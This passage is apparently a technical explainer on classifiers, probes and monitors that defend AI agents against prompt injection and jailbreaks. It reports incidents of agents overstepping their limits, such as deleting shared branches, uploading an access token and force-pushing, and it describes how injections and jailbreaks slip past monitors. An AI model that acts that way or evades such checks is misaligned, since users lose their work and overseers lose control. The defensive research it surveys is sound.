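4. The classifier converts the logits into a probability.

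The last step uses only *z*, the malicious logit minus the benign one. The sigmoid function converts *z* into the probability that the text is malicious, *p* = 1 / (1 + e^−*z*). If the malicious logit is 4.0 and the benign one is 1.5, *z* is 2.5 and *p* is about 0.92.

Training adjusts the weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss, −*y* log *p* − (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*), where *y* is 1 for an attack and 0 for a harmless text. If the example above is an attack, a score of 0.92 gives a loss of about 0.08. If it is harmless, the same score gives a loss of about 2.6, so training corrects confident mistakes most strongly.

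Prompt Guard 2 adds a second term to the loss, based on a quantity called energy. For two logits, energy is −log(e^*z*₁ + e^*z*₂), which becomes strongly negative when either logit is large. According to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 Model Card*, this term penalizes strongly negative energy on harmless prompts. The penalty discourages the model from fitting the harmless examples in its training data too closely, which would make it unreliable on other kinds of harmless text.

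Meta reports two measures of the classifier's performance. One is the AUC (or AUROC), the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The other is the share of attacks the classifier detects when the threshold allows a false positive rate of 1%.

| Model | AUC, English | Attacks detected at 1% false positives | AUC, several languages | Time for 512 tokens |
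|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 0.987 | 21.2% | 0.983 | 92.4 ms |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86 million parameters | 0.998 | 97.5% | 0.995 | 92.4 ms |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22 million parameters | 0.995 | 88.7% | 0.942 | 19.3 ms |

The old version's AUC is almost as high as the new one's, but the old version missed nearly four in five attacks at a false positive rate that a developer might accept. The smaller model's performance drops most in languages other than English, because its base model has no multilingual version. Its speed advantage depends on the hardware. Lan and colleagues measured about 45 milliseconds for both sizes on their set-up.

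These are Meta's figures on a private benchmark of direct jailbreaks, so they don't show how well Prompt Guard 2 finds injections in tool results. Prompt Guard 2 also defines attacks narrowly, labeling a text malicious only if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions. The first version had a separate label for text that might cause a model to follow instructions by accident, but Meta dropped it as too broad to be useful. Under the current definition, the competition injection that told an email agent to hide a deadline message could count as benign, so a classifier that worked exactly as Meta intends could let it through.

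This probably helps explain why, at a threshold of 0.5, both sizes missed more than 90% of the attacks in Lan and colleagues' test, most of which were indirect injections. The 86-million-parameter model gave the attacks it missed an average probability of only about 1%. Developers can make such scores less extreme with temperature scaling, which divides *z* by a constant *T* before applying the sigmoid. With *T* at 2, the example's 0.92 becomes 0.78. Scaling raised the average score of the missed attacks to 29% but caught none of them, because dividing *z* by a positive constant never changes the order of the scores or moves one across 0.5.

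Meta also includes Prompt Guard 2 in *LlamaFirewall* (2025), an open-source set of guardrails for agents. To improve accuracy, Meta recommends fine-tuning the classifier on text from the application it will protect.

### Harmless text with suspicious words

ProtectAI's second DeBERTa model flags a sentence almost identical to the harmless question "Can I ignore this warning in my code?" Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, traced the error to the model giving the word "ignore" far more weight than the rest of the sentence, a problem they call over-defense. A classifier trained on attacks that say "ignore previous instructions" can reduce its loss by reacting to the word alone, and its training data may contain too few harmless uses of the word to correct this.

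Li and Liu built a test called NotInject to measure the problem. They ranked words by frequency in a collection of attacks and in a collection of ordinary prompts, then kept those that ranked much higher among the attacks. GPT-4o-mini and three human reviewers removed the irrelevant ones. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 harmless texts, a third of them with one of these trigger words, a third with two and a third with three. Li and Liu also tested each classifier on ordinary harmless text and on attacks.

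| Classifier | NotInject texts correctly passed | Other harmless texts correctly passed | Attacks detected | Time per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 0.9% | 26.8% | 97.1% | 15 ms |
| ProtectAI v2 | 56.6% | 86.2% | 48.6% | 16 ms |
| Lakera Guard | 87.6% | 90.9% | 53.2% | 710 ms |
| Llama Guard 3 | 99.7% | 95.2% | 28.3% | 787 ms |
| GPT-4o as judge | 86.7% | 90.8% | 79.1% | 7,907 ms |
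| PIGuard | 87.3% | 85.7% | 77.4% | 15 ms |

Prompt Guard 1 detected nearly every attack because it flagged nearly everything. Llama Guard 3, a larger model that Meta built to detect harmful content, flagged too little and missed attacks. All the NotInject texts are harmless, so a classifier that never flagged anything would score 100% on them. The NotInject column is therefore informative only alongside the column for attacks, and Li and Liu's comparison of ProtectAI's 56.6% with the 50% expected from random guessing doesn't mean much.

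PIGuard is Li and Liu's own classifier. They first called it InjecGuard and changed the name over a licensing issue, according to its page on Hugging Face, and it appeared at a 2025 conference as *PIGuard*. They trained it on 61,089 harmless texts and 15,666 injections from 20 public datasets. Because some formats, such as spreadsheets and log files, were rare in that data, 435 of the examples were new ones that GPT-4o-mini had written in 17 formats. Their remedy for over-defense then worked as follows:

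1. They trained the classifier in the normal way.
2. They fed it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. No single token is an attack, so any token that the classifier flagged had acquired a false association.
3. GPT-4o-mini wrote 1,000 harmless texts containing random combinations of the flagged tokens.
4. They added these texts to the training data and trained a new classifier from scratch.

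The remedy raised the share of NotInject texts that the classifier passed from 64.3% to 87.3%, and the share of attacks it detected from 76.0% to 77.4%. Retraining from scratch was necessary, since continuing to train the old classifier on the new texts raised the NotInject figure to only 68.1%. A standard technique for removing such shortcuts raised the NotInject figure to 86.7% but cut detection to 65.5%. The experiment also showed that more training data can easily increase false alarms. Adding the 435 examples in unusual formats had improved detection by almost six points but lowered the NotInject figure from 75.2% to 64.3%.

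The 87.3% may somewhat overstate how well PIGuard handles harmless text. PIGuard never trained on NotInject, but the same model generated both the test and PIGuard's 1,000 corrective texts, using one, two or three suspicious words per text in each set. Harmless emails from a law firm or a security team could be harder to classify correctly. Li and Liu warn that NotInject may not cover specialized fields such as healthcare and finance.

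Meta seems to have fixed most of this problem in Prompt Guard 2. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Prompt Guard* reports that it flagged only 3.2% of the NotInject texts in Mozilla.ai's own test. It detected 97% of the attacks from Gandalf, a game in which players try to talk a model into revealing a password, but its F1 score on the Deepset collection was only 0.24. These results are consistent with a classifier tuned to explicit overrides.

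Over-defense also affects models trained to resist injections. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) describes adding attack-related words to safe prompts and counting how often these models and guard classifiers refused them. In the worst case, a single added word raised false refusals by 50%.

### Language models as judges

A developer can use a general-purpose language model as an input classifier by giving it the text and asking whether the text contains an attack. The model needs no special training, and the developer can also show it the user's request. The model could then detect a mismatch that a small encoder cannot, such as an instruction to forward mail when the user asked only for draft replies.

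The wording of a judge model's instructions matters a good deal. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (Le, Goh and Tang, 2026), from the Singapore government's technology agency, describes a judge that screens prompts for the country's public-service chatbots. The instructions tell the judge to strip away any framing, such as a claim that the request is for a novel, then categorize the request and estimate the potential harm. The judge must then argue against its own draft verdict before giving a final one with high, medium or low confidence. The system converts this into a score from 0 ("safe, high confidence") to 1 ("attack, high confidence") in steps of 0.2. The same models did worse with simpler instructions from OpenAI that asked directly for a verdict and a confidence score.

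The test set had 770 harmless prompts from real chatbot traffic and 159 attacks generated by GPT-4o. At a threshold of 0.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite reached an F1 score of 0.84 in 1.5 seconds per prompt, and GPT-5.1 reached 0.87 in 4 seconds. ProtectAI's encoder scored 0.35 and Meta's Prompt Guard 0.23, both in 0.04 seconds. Extra time to reason did not help any of the language-model judges.

Le and colleagues also combined judges by taking a weighted average of their scores. The best trio reached 0.90, compared with 0.88 for the best single judge with its threshold chosen the same way. Every group of four did worse than the best trio drawn from that group.

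The gap between judges and encoders is probably smaller for agents than these scores suggest. Many of the attacks were requests for forbidden content disguised as fiction or research, which Prompt Guard 2 isn't meant to detect. The judge's instructions would also need rewriting before it could screen tool results, because under them it treats operational commands such as "restore the previous version" as harmless, however forcefully the user phrases them. That makes sense for text from the user, but in a stranger's email such a command may be the attack.

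*CourtGuard* (Wu and Maslowski, 2025) uses three copies of a model to classify a text. One argues that the text is an injection, one argues that it is harmless, and the third reads both arguments and decides. The paper compares this with a single judge, using small models that run on an ordinary computer. With Gemma 3 12B, the three-copy system correctly passed 73.6% of the harmless NotInject texts, up from 58.5% with a single judge, but detected only 73.8% of 5,000 email injections, down from 95.7%. With Llama 3.3 8B, detection fell from 59.8% to 14.9%. Only Phi-4-mini detected more attacks with three copies, and it still found just a quarter of them. One likely reason for the missed attacks is that the copy arguing that a text is harmless will find an innocent explanation for an attack as readily as for a real email. The choice of model mattered more than the arrangement, since the three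 single judges detected from 17% to 96% of the same emails.

Judges are also slow. Lan and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 took 3.9 seconds per text. An agent that reads 100 tool results in sequence would wait six and a half minutes for that judge, compared with about four seconds for Prompt Guard 2. But GPT-5.5 separated attacks from harmless text better than any other classifier in the comparison, with an AUC of 0.90 against 0.76 for the larger Prompt Guard 2.

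### Planted answers and rewritten inputs

Known-answer detection tests how a text affects a language model, rather than asking the model to judge the text. The detector tells the model to repeat a secret string and ignore whatever follows, then adds the suspect text. If the model returns the string, the text probably contained nothing that acted on it as an instruction. If the string is missing, something in the text diverted the model. This test catches an injection with unfamiliar wording as long as the injection works on the detection model.

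That condition is also the weakness, because an attack may divert the agent but not the detection model. *DataSentinel* (2025) addresses this by training the detection model against an optimizer. In the inner step, the optimizer searches for injections that leave the secret string in place and so escape detection. In the outer step, training adjusts the detection model so that it loses the string when it reads those injections but keeps it when it reads clean text. Alternating the two steps approximately solves min over *θ* of max over *x* of *L*(*θ*, *x*), where *θ* is the detection model's parameters, *x* is the injection and *L* is the detection loss.

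Plain known-answer detection had a false positive rate of up to 10% on some tasks and missed up to 21% of injections written by an optimizer. DataSentinel's false positive rate was close to zero throughout, and it missed at most 7% of attacks of each of the nine existing types tested. It also remained effective against three adaptive attacks, as long as the injected task differed from the user's. This condition matters for agents because an attack on an email assistant can be an ordinary email task with one harmful detail.

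Other filters change the text instead of only scoring it. *PromptArmor* (2025) uses an off-the-shelf language model, separate from the agent, to find and remove the injected passage before the agent reads the rest. This model can compare the text with the user's task, so it may detect an instruction that is suspicious only in context. This is the passage-cutting response described above, with the model choosing where to cut. It has the same drawback when the model is wrong, and the model also has to read the attacker's text.

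A more drastic kind of rewriting keeps the text from the agent. Munirathinam cites DualView, a 2026 system in which the agent works with symbols that stand for the content, while the person sees the original. The agent can move or file a document without reading it, but it can't draft a reply to an email it sees only as a symbol.

### Probes

A probe uses computation that the agent's model does anyway. As a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces an activation vector, a list of typically thousands of numbers that encode information about the token and the text before it. A probe takes one of these vectors, often from the last token of the input, and calculates

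score = sigmoid(**w**·**h** + *b*)

Here **h** is the activation vector, **w** holds one learned weight for each entry of **h**, and *b* is a learned constant. The product **w**·**h** is the sum of the entries, each multiplied by its weight. An encoder makes the same calculation in its last layer, except that here **h** comes from the agent's model. Developers train **w** and *b* on clean and injected examples, usually with the same cross-entropy loss, and leave the agent's model unchanged.

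If **h** has 4,000 entries, the score takes about 4,000 multiplications. A large language model needs billions to process a single token, so the probe adds negligible computation. The activations can also reflect the user's request, which comes earlier in the same context window. But the developer needs access to the model's internals, which customers who use a model through a company's interface don't have. Each new model also needs a new probe, because the same entry in **h** will mean something different.

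It is less clear what a probe detects. An injection can be present in the context without influencing the model, and a probe trained to tell clean inputs from injected ones may respond to its presence alone. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (October 2026), a study from the security company Operant AI, Gupta and Tembey tested this on two open-weight models. They ran 2,000 injections against each model. Qwen3.6 obeyed 800 and Gemma 4 obeyed 569. They then measured how well five internal detectors could tell the successful attacks from 1,000 harmless inputs, and did the same for the failed attacks, using the same harmless inputs. The table shows the AUROC.

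| Detector | Qwen, successful attacks | Qwen, failed attacks | Gemma, successful attacks | Gemma, failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| J-lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Role Confusion | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |

PIShield is a probe of the kind described above, trained on clean and injected inputs. Gupta and Tembey use J-lens, which translates activations into words, to check for concepts related to attacks. PIShield and J-lens were better at detecting attacks that failed. Attention Tracker measures how far the model's attention shifts from the user's instruction to the injected one, and Role Confusion measures how closely the model's representation of untrusted text resembles that of a system prompt. These two and the exposure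 probe, which predicts whether the latest tool result contained an injection, were better at detecting attacks that succeeded.

Gupta and Tembey's explanation is that a blatant injection produces a strong internal signal that something is wrong, which also helps the model refuse, while a subtler injection may influence the answer without producing much of a signal. PIShield had the best overall AUROC on Gemma, at 0.935, but part of that score came from detecting attacks that would have done no harm anyway.

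The training labels don't fully explain the split. Dong and colleagues trained the exposure probe to detect the presence of an injection too, yet it did better on successful attacks. The successful and failed attacks also differed in wording and length. The researchers had replaced some failed attacks with strengthened versions that all used one template, and these made up 234 of Gemma's 569 successes, so a detector could have been responding to the template. That can't be the whole explanation, because only 53 of Qwen's 800 successes were replacements and Qwen's results showed the same pattern.

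Better evidence comes from BASIS, a 2026 study by Qin and colleagues that Gupta and Tembey cite. Its probe for the presence of an injection had an AUROC of 1.000 across six models, but only 0.707 when the same score was used to predict which attacks would succeed. A probe trained directly on attack success reached 0.953. Developers can therefore train a probe for either property but shouldn't assume that it will predict the other equally well. A probe for attack success can run only after the model has read the text, but the harness can still stop the next tool call.

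### Anthropic's probes warn instead of blocking

In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a probe scans the result of each tool call, including files, web pages and command output. If the content looks like an attempt to take over the agent, the harness passes it on with a warning to treat it as suspect and return to the user's request. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes the same process for its browser extension, where Claude may also check with the user before acting. Anthropic calls these detectors probes, but its articles on the two products don't explain which activations they read. A separate classifier later reviews the agent's proposed actions and can block them.

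A warning suits a coding agent, which needs many of the instructions it reads. Because a false alarm does little harm, the developer can also set a lower threshold and flag more real attacks.

The model still has to act on the warning, though, and it may recognize an attack without resisting it. Gupta and Tembey cite an experiment in which Dong and colleagues examined 634 turns where Qwen3-8B had read an injection and the exposure probe had flagged it. In 47.0% of these turns, the model wrote that it saw a risk but then failed to act defensively. In another 30.9%, it didn't mention the risk. A warning might help in the second group, but in the first the model already had the information a warning would provide. Qwen3-8B is small, and larger models may make better use of a warning.

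In Anthropic's own tests, warnings alone reduced successful attacks only slightly. In its current browser test, attacks that reached Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 17.6% of the time without safeguards and 16.7% with the November 2025 probes. Anthropic has since retrained the probes to cover more types of attack. Attack success rates for newer models are close to zero, but Anthropic tested those models with the probes and the action classifier together, so the results don't show how much the warnings contributed.

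## Classifiers that check what the agent says and does

An input classifier has to judge a text before the agent responds to it. An output classifier judges the response, which may be a reply to the user or a tool call. If the agent ignored the injection, the response will contain nothing to flag. Developers first learned to screen replies, mainly to stop jailbreaks.

### Scoring a reply as the model writes it

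Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe a pair of classifiers that Anthropic built to keep Claude from giving out information about weapons. The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules about what the model may and may not discuss. In the chemical weapons version, explaining high-school chemistry is fine and purifying restricted chemicals is not. The developers turn these rules into a classifier as follows:

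1. A language model without safety training writes requests that cover every category in the rules, then writes harmless and harmful replies to them.
2. Another model removes the examples in which the first one refused to answer.
3. Models translate and paraphrase the remaining examples and combine them with known jailbreak techniques. A further model invents new jailbreaks.
4. The developers add a large pool of ordinary harmless text and fine-tune a language model on the whole collection.

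If a new threat appears, they can edit the rules and generate new data.

The input classifier reads the user's prompt before Claude answers. The output classifier has to work while Claude is still writing, because the user reads the reply as it appears. After every token, it estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful. If the estimate passes the threshold, the harness cuts the reply off.

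For a reply of *T* tokens, training minimizes

λ·*L*ₙₜₚ + Σ BCE(*y*, *p*ₜ), summed over *t* = 1 … *T*

Here *y* is 1 if the whole reply is harmful and 0 otherwise, *p*ₜ is the classifier's estimate of *y* after *t* tokens, and BCE is the cross-entropy loss that encoders also use. *L*ₙₜₚ is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, which keeps the classifier from drifting too far from the language model it started as, and λ is the weight on this loss. Early in training, *p*ₜ is the score at token *t*. It gradually becomes the highest score so far, to match how the harness uses it, because the harness can't undo a decision to stop.

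Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most questions in a field. They submitted 113 reports, but none described an attack that got answers to all ten target questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which is far too much for a real product.

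Sharma and colleagues then built a version with smaller classifiers, new thresholds and a much longer list of permitted content. It cut the success rate of automated jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. It added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate in a sample of 5,000 real conversations and 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The thousands of hours of human attacks were against the prototype, so they are only weak evidence of how the cheaper version would have held up. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* mentions one universal jailbreak that a participant found during a bug bounty program.

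The tests also exposed a problem outside the classifiers. One report looked like a universal jailbreak until the researchers found that the surrounding software had kept sending up to 128 tokens of text after the output classifier flagged the reply.

### Judging the request and the reply together

Separate classifiers for the prompt and the reply can both miss harm that is only apparent when the two are read together. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and then keeps scoring the reply in light of it. This made serious jailbreaks rarer but used 50% more compute than the old pair.

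They offset the extra computation with a cascade. A classifier about a third the size of the main one screens all traffic and passes on only the roughly 10% that it flags. Its threshold for flagging can be low because a false alarm leads to a second check by the main classifier instead of a refusal.

In the final version, a probe on Claude's activations screens traffic first and sends about 5.5% of it to the larger classifier. The system then combines their logits: *z* = 0.55 *z*(probe) + 0.45 *z*(classifier). The two make fairly different mistakes, so the combination catches more than either alone.

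Training a probe to score a reply in progress is awkward because the label applies to the whole exchange. A harmful reply may open with a harmless paragraph, and ordinary training would penalize the probe for scoring that paragraph as harmless. Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's logits over 16 consecutive tokens to get *z̄*ₜ, then weight the loss at each position by

*w*ₜ = exp(*z̄*ₜ/τ) / Σ exp(*z̄*ₛ/τ), summed over all positions *s*

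where τ controls how sharply the weight concentrates on the highest scores. Positions with low scores get almost no weight, so the harmless opening barely counts. A confident false alarm gets a great deal of weight, as it should, because one is enough to cut off a reply.

The table compares the four designs. A jailbreak is serious if it got the model to answer more than five of the eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

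| Design | Compute, relative to the 2025 design | Serious jailbreaks found | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers (2025 design) | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

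The saving in compute is the clearest result. The final system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier, and Anthropic puts its overhead at roughly 1% on Claude Opus 4 traffic.

Most of the drop in refusals must have come from something other than the new architecture. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from the earlier 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 2025 design had a refusal rate of only 0.073% when Cunningham and colleagues ran it themselves.

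The jailbreak counts are too small to rank the three newer designs. Together they let through 8 serious jailbreaks in about 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old design. This is decent evidence that reading both sides of the conversation helps. No one in the bounty program found a universal jailbreak for the cascade of two classifiers, but expert testers outside the program found one using automated tools and considerable effort.

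All these classifiers learned to recognize dangerous subject matter, so their scores don't apply to a request to forward some email. An agent's developer can still borrow the architecture by judging the response alongside the request, running a low-compute check on everything, and reserving the high-compute check for the few cases that look suspicious.

### Why a harmful tool call can look ordinary

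A hijacked agent does most of its damage through tool calls. A call that copies a user's mailbox to an outside address could be theft, or it could be what the user wants when changing jobs. An action classifier therefore has to determine whether the user asked for the action.

Asking the same question also catches harm that involves no attacker. Anthropic keeps a log of incidents in which its own agents did more than they should have. While trying to help, one agent deleted branches of a shared code repository after misreading an instruction, another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to restructure a live database.

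Anthropic distinguishes four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action: it is overeager, it misjudges how far the effects will reach, an injection has hijacked it, or it is pursuing a goal of its own. Blocking the action works in all four cases. Anthropic tuned its action classifier mainly on overeagerness and honest mistakes, because it had real examples of those.

### Which actions auto mode checks

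Anthropic's classifier is part of auto mode, a setting in Claude Code that replaces most permission prompts. The company described its design in March 2026 and made it the default for individual and team plans in August. When the agent proposes a tool call, the harness goes through these steps:

1. It applies the user's own prohibitions. Rules that deny an action, or that require asking first, take effect before the classifier runs, according to Anthropic's configuration guide.
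2. It allows tools that can't change anything, such as reading files, searching text and navigating code. It also allows actions covered by the user's narrower permission rules, such as one for running a code formatter.
3. It allows the agent to create and edit files inside the project folder. The user can review these changes later through version control, and routine coding would be slow if each edit had to wait for a classifier.
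4. It sends everything else to the action classifier, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services, changes to files elsewhere on the computer and requests to start another agent.

Auto mode suspends any permission rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, because otherwise the most dangerous commands would never reach the classifier. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 5% of active command-line users had a rule allowing any shell command, and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python, which allow almost as much.

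Because of the shortcut for project files, an injection that makes the agent write bad code into the project will pass step 3, and the user has to find the code in review. If the agent later tries to run the code, that command goes to the classifier.

The classifier is a general-purpose language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the March version) with a long set of instructions. It works in two stages. In the first, a fast filter, the model reads the instructions and the record of the session, then outputs a single token, yes or no. It is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If the filter doesn't flag the action, the action runs. If the filter does flag it, the model rereads the same text with a different final instruction, which tells it to reason through the case before deciding. Because the rest of the text is identical, the system can reuse nearly all of the computation from the first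 stage.

Anthropic instructs the classifier to judge an action by what it would do, even if the command looks harmless. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier has to consider the script's contents. It treats a chain of commands as one action. It also interprets the user's words narrowly, so "can we fix this?" counts as a question and doesn't authorize any action.

The classifier compares each action with more than twenty default rules. They cover destroying data or sending it outside, weakening security, running untrusted code, using credentials the agent happened to find, and bypassing review on shared systems. The classifier then checks for exceptions, such as installing a package the project already lists, and finally considers whether the user authorized the action. By default it trusts only the repository the agent is working in, so users have to list any company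 servers or domains they also want it to trust.

### Hiding the agent's reasoning from the classifier

The action classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's prose, including its reasoning, and all tool results.

The system removes the agent's prose from the classifier's input because that prose could lead the classifier to a bad decision. An agent that wants to delete something may write that the user implicitly approved this earlier, and a classifier that reads this may allow the deletion. The system also removes tool results because injections arrive in them. Suppose a file tells the agent to send the project's passwords to a web address for "validation", and the agent obeys. The classifier never reads the file, but its input still shows that the agent is about to send passwords to an outside address and that the user didn't ask for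 this.

Anthropic also tried giving the classifier other inputs. When it also read the agent's prose and the tool results, it did worse on the test of overeager actions, perhaps because the record was longer and the agent's account of events influenced the decision. When it read only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had clearly requested.

If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, a classifier that doesn't see tool results can't tell whether the agent looked up the job ID or guessed it. Anthropic accepts this limitation because removing tool results makes the classifier more resistant to injections.

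Anthropic has since restored some of the missing context. The classifier now receives the current state of the repository before the agent runs a command that could discard unsaved work. Before the agent uploads code, the classifier also receives information on whether the destination is public, private or trusted. Anthropic made these changes after the safety company Apollo Research found attacks that the classifier missed. The classifier still does not see every web page and file the agent has read.

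Claude's browser extension uses the same mechanism, but its classifier can also receive the latest screenshot, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*. The screenshot helps the classifier judge a click by showing what is at that spot on the screen. But it can also contain the attacker's text, so the browser version gives up some of the isolation that protects the classifier in Claude Code.

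### Handoffs, denials and retries

Coding agents often delegate part of a job to a subagent, a second agent with its own context window. In that window, the main agent's instructions take the place of the user's message. If an injection has already hijacked the main agent, its request for a harmful action will look as if the user authorized it. Auto mode therefore runs the classifier when the main agent delegates a task, while the user's real request is still available, and can refuse the handoff.

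The harness runs the classifier again when the subagent finishes, because the subagent may have read an injection while working. This time the classifier reviews everything the subagent did. If it finds a problem, the harness still passes the results to the main agent but adds a warning.

When the classifier blocks an ordinary action, the session continues, and the agent gets the reason as a tool result, along with an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the block. After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in total, the harness stops the agent and asks the user how to proceed. If there is no user to ask, as in an automated job, the harness ends the process.

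This keeps false alarms from disrupting the agent much, since most require only one extra attempt. It also limits how often a hijacked agent can try variations on the same harmful action. Twenty blocked attempts is still a fair number, though, and any attempt the classifier allows takes effect immediately.

### What the second stage gains and loses

Anthropic measured both stages on three sets of actions: 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' agents, 52 real overeager actions that employees had either refused at the time or flagged afterward, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

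| | False positives, real traffic | Misses, real overeager actions | Misses, synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Fast filter, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage reviews only actions that the fast filter has flagged, and it can only let them through or leave them blocked. It can therefore only reduce false positives and increase misses. On real traffic, the fast filter would have blocked about 850 of the 10,000 calls, and the reasoning stage released all but about 40 of them. It cleared around 95% of the false alarms, but it also wrongly cleared about 11% of the overeager actions and about 4% of the data leaks that the filter had caught.

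For a coding agent, this is probably a good tradeoff. If a harness blocked one action in twelve, people would go back to turning off the checks. But the 17% should worry anyone who plans to leave an agent unsupervised with access to something valuable.

The miss rate is also imprecise, because it is based on about 9 misses among only 52 actions. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The set also leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed, which may well be harder for a classifier to detect. The figure for data leaks rests on far more cases, but a model wrote them, and real leaks may be less obvious.

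### Consent is harder to judge than danger

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

One user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of proposed changes to shared code). The agent tried to force-push, which overwrites the history and can destroy other people's work. The classifier identified the force-push and its risks but treated the user's request as permission. In other cases, it treated the user's approval of a similar action earlier in the session as approval for the new one.

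Danger is easier to judge than consent because the evidence is mostly in the command. A command that deletes a database does so whatever the user said. Judging consent means deciding how much a short, casual sentence was meant to cover, and people often disagree about this. Someone who says "clean up the PR" might be happy with a force-push on a branch that only they use but furious about one on a shared branch. Anthropic tried to fix the problem by rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

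It has since stopped accepting user consent as a reason to approve the most damaging actions. For example, the classifier should now never approve sending code or secrets outside, even if the user appears to have asked for it. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. This is less convenient, but it keeps a vague sentence from authorizing such actions.

How bad a 17% miss rate is also depends on what would happen without the classifier. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

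The comparison probably favors auto mode a little. The testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, and the commands were obviously dangerous, so the study mostly avoided the ambiguous requests that the classifier handles worst. But users also approve 97% of prompts in normal work, according to Anthropic's August figure. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

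### How Meta, Google and OpenAI check actions

Three other companies have published designs for the same job, and they disagree about what the checker should read. Meta's *AlignmentCheck* describes one of the scanners in LlamaFirewall, the package that also includes Prompt Guard 2. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) presents Google's User Alignment Critic. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the equivalent in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

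| Check | What it reads | When it runs | What happens after a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode (Anthropic) | User messages and tool calls | Before any tool call that fixed rules haven't settled | The agent gets the reason and tries another way; 3 blocks in a row or 20 in total stop it |
| AlignmentCheck (Meta) | The user's goal, the agent's reasoning and the whole record of its actions | While the agent works | The harness stops the agent or asks a person |
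| User Alignment Critic (Google) | The user's goal and metadata about the proposed action | After planning, before each action | The agent gets feedback and replans; repeated failures can return control to the user |
| Auto-review (OpenAI) | User messages, the agent's visible updates, tool calls and tool results | When an action would cross the sandbox boundary | The agent gets the reason and tries another way; 3 denials in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews, stop it |

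**AlignmentCheck** reads more than the other classifiers do, comparing all of the agent's reasoning and actions so far with the user's original request. It uses a language model prompted with a few worked examples. In the example from Meta's *Alignment Check Scanner Tutorial*, an agent books an appointment, emails a confirmation as requested, and then tries to attach a malicious file. AlignmentCheck returns a score of 1.0, an explanation that the attachment is unrelated to the task, and a decision that a person must step in.

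A checker that reads the agent's reasoning can catch an attack earlier than one that reads only actions, because the agent may write that it is following instructions from a web page well before it does anything harmful. But a hijacked agent's reasoning may also contain a persuasive case for the attacker's request, which is why Anthropic removes the reasoning. Anthropic regards the approaches as complementary, since an agent can hide its intentions in its reasoning and still reveal them in its actions, or the reverse.

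*Cybersecurity for Agents*, DeepLearning.AI's summary of Meta's paper, reports that AlignmentCheck detected 83% of attacks in a private dataset, with a false positive rate of 2.5%. It ran on Llama 4 Maverick, a fairly large model. That false positive rate is about six times auto mode's rate on real traffic, though the two tests used different data. In 2025 *LlamaFirewall* described this check as "still experimental", though Meta was using the package in production.

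**The User Alignment Critic**, a separate Gemini model, receives the least input. It sees only metadata about each action the agent proposes and no unfiltered web content, so a hostile page cannot influence it directly. Parker acknowledges that the critic has less context than the agent but argues that its job is also simpler, because it only has to approve or reject. A variant of the critic decides whether a new website is relevant to the task before the agent may visit it. Chrome also tries to get the user's permission before the agent sends a message or completes a purchase, so the critic isn't the last defense for those actions. Parker gives no error rates, so it is hard to know how much the missing context reduces the critic's accuracy.

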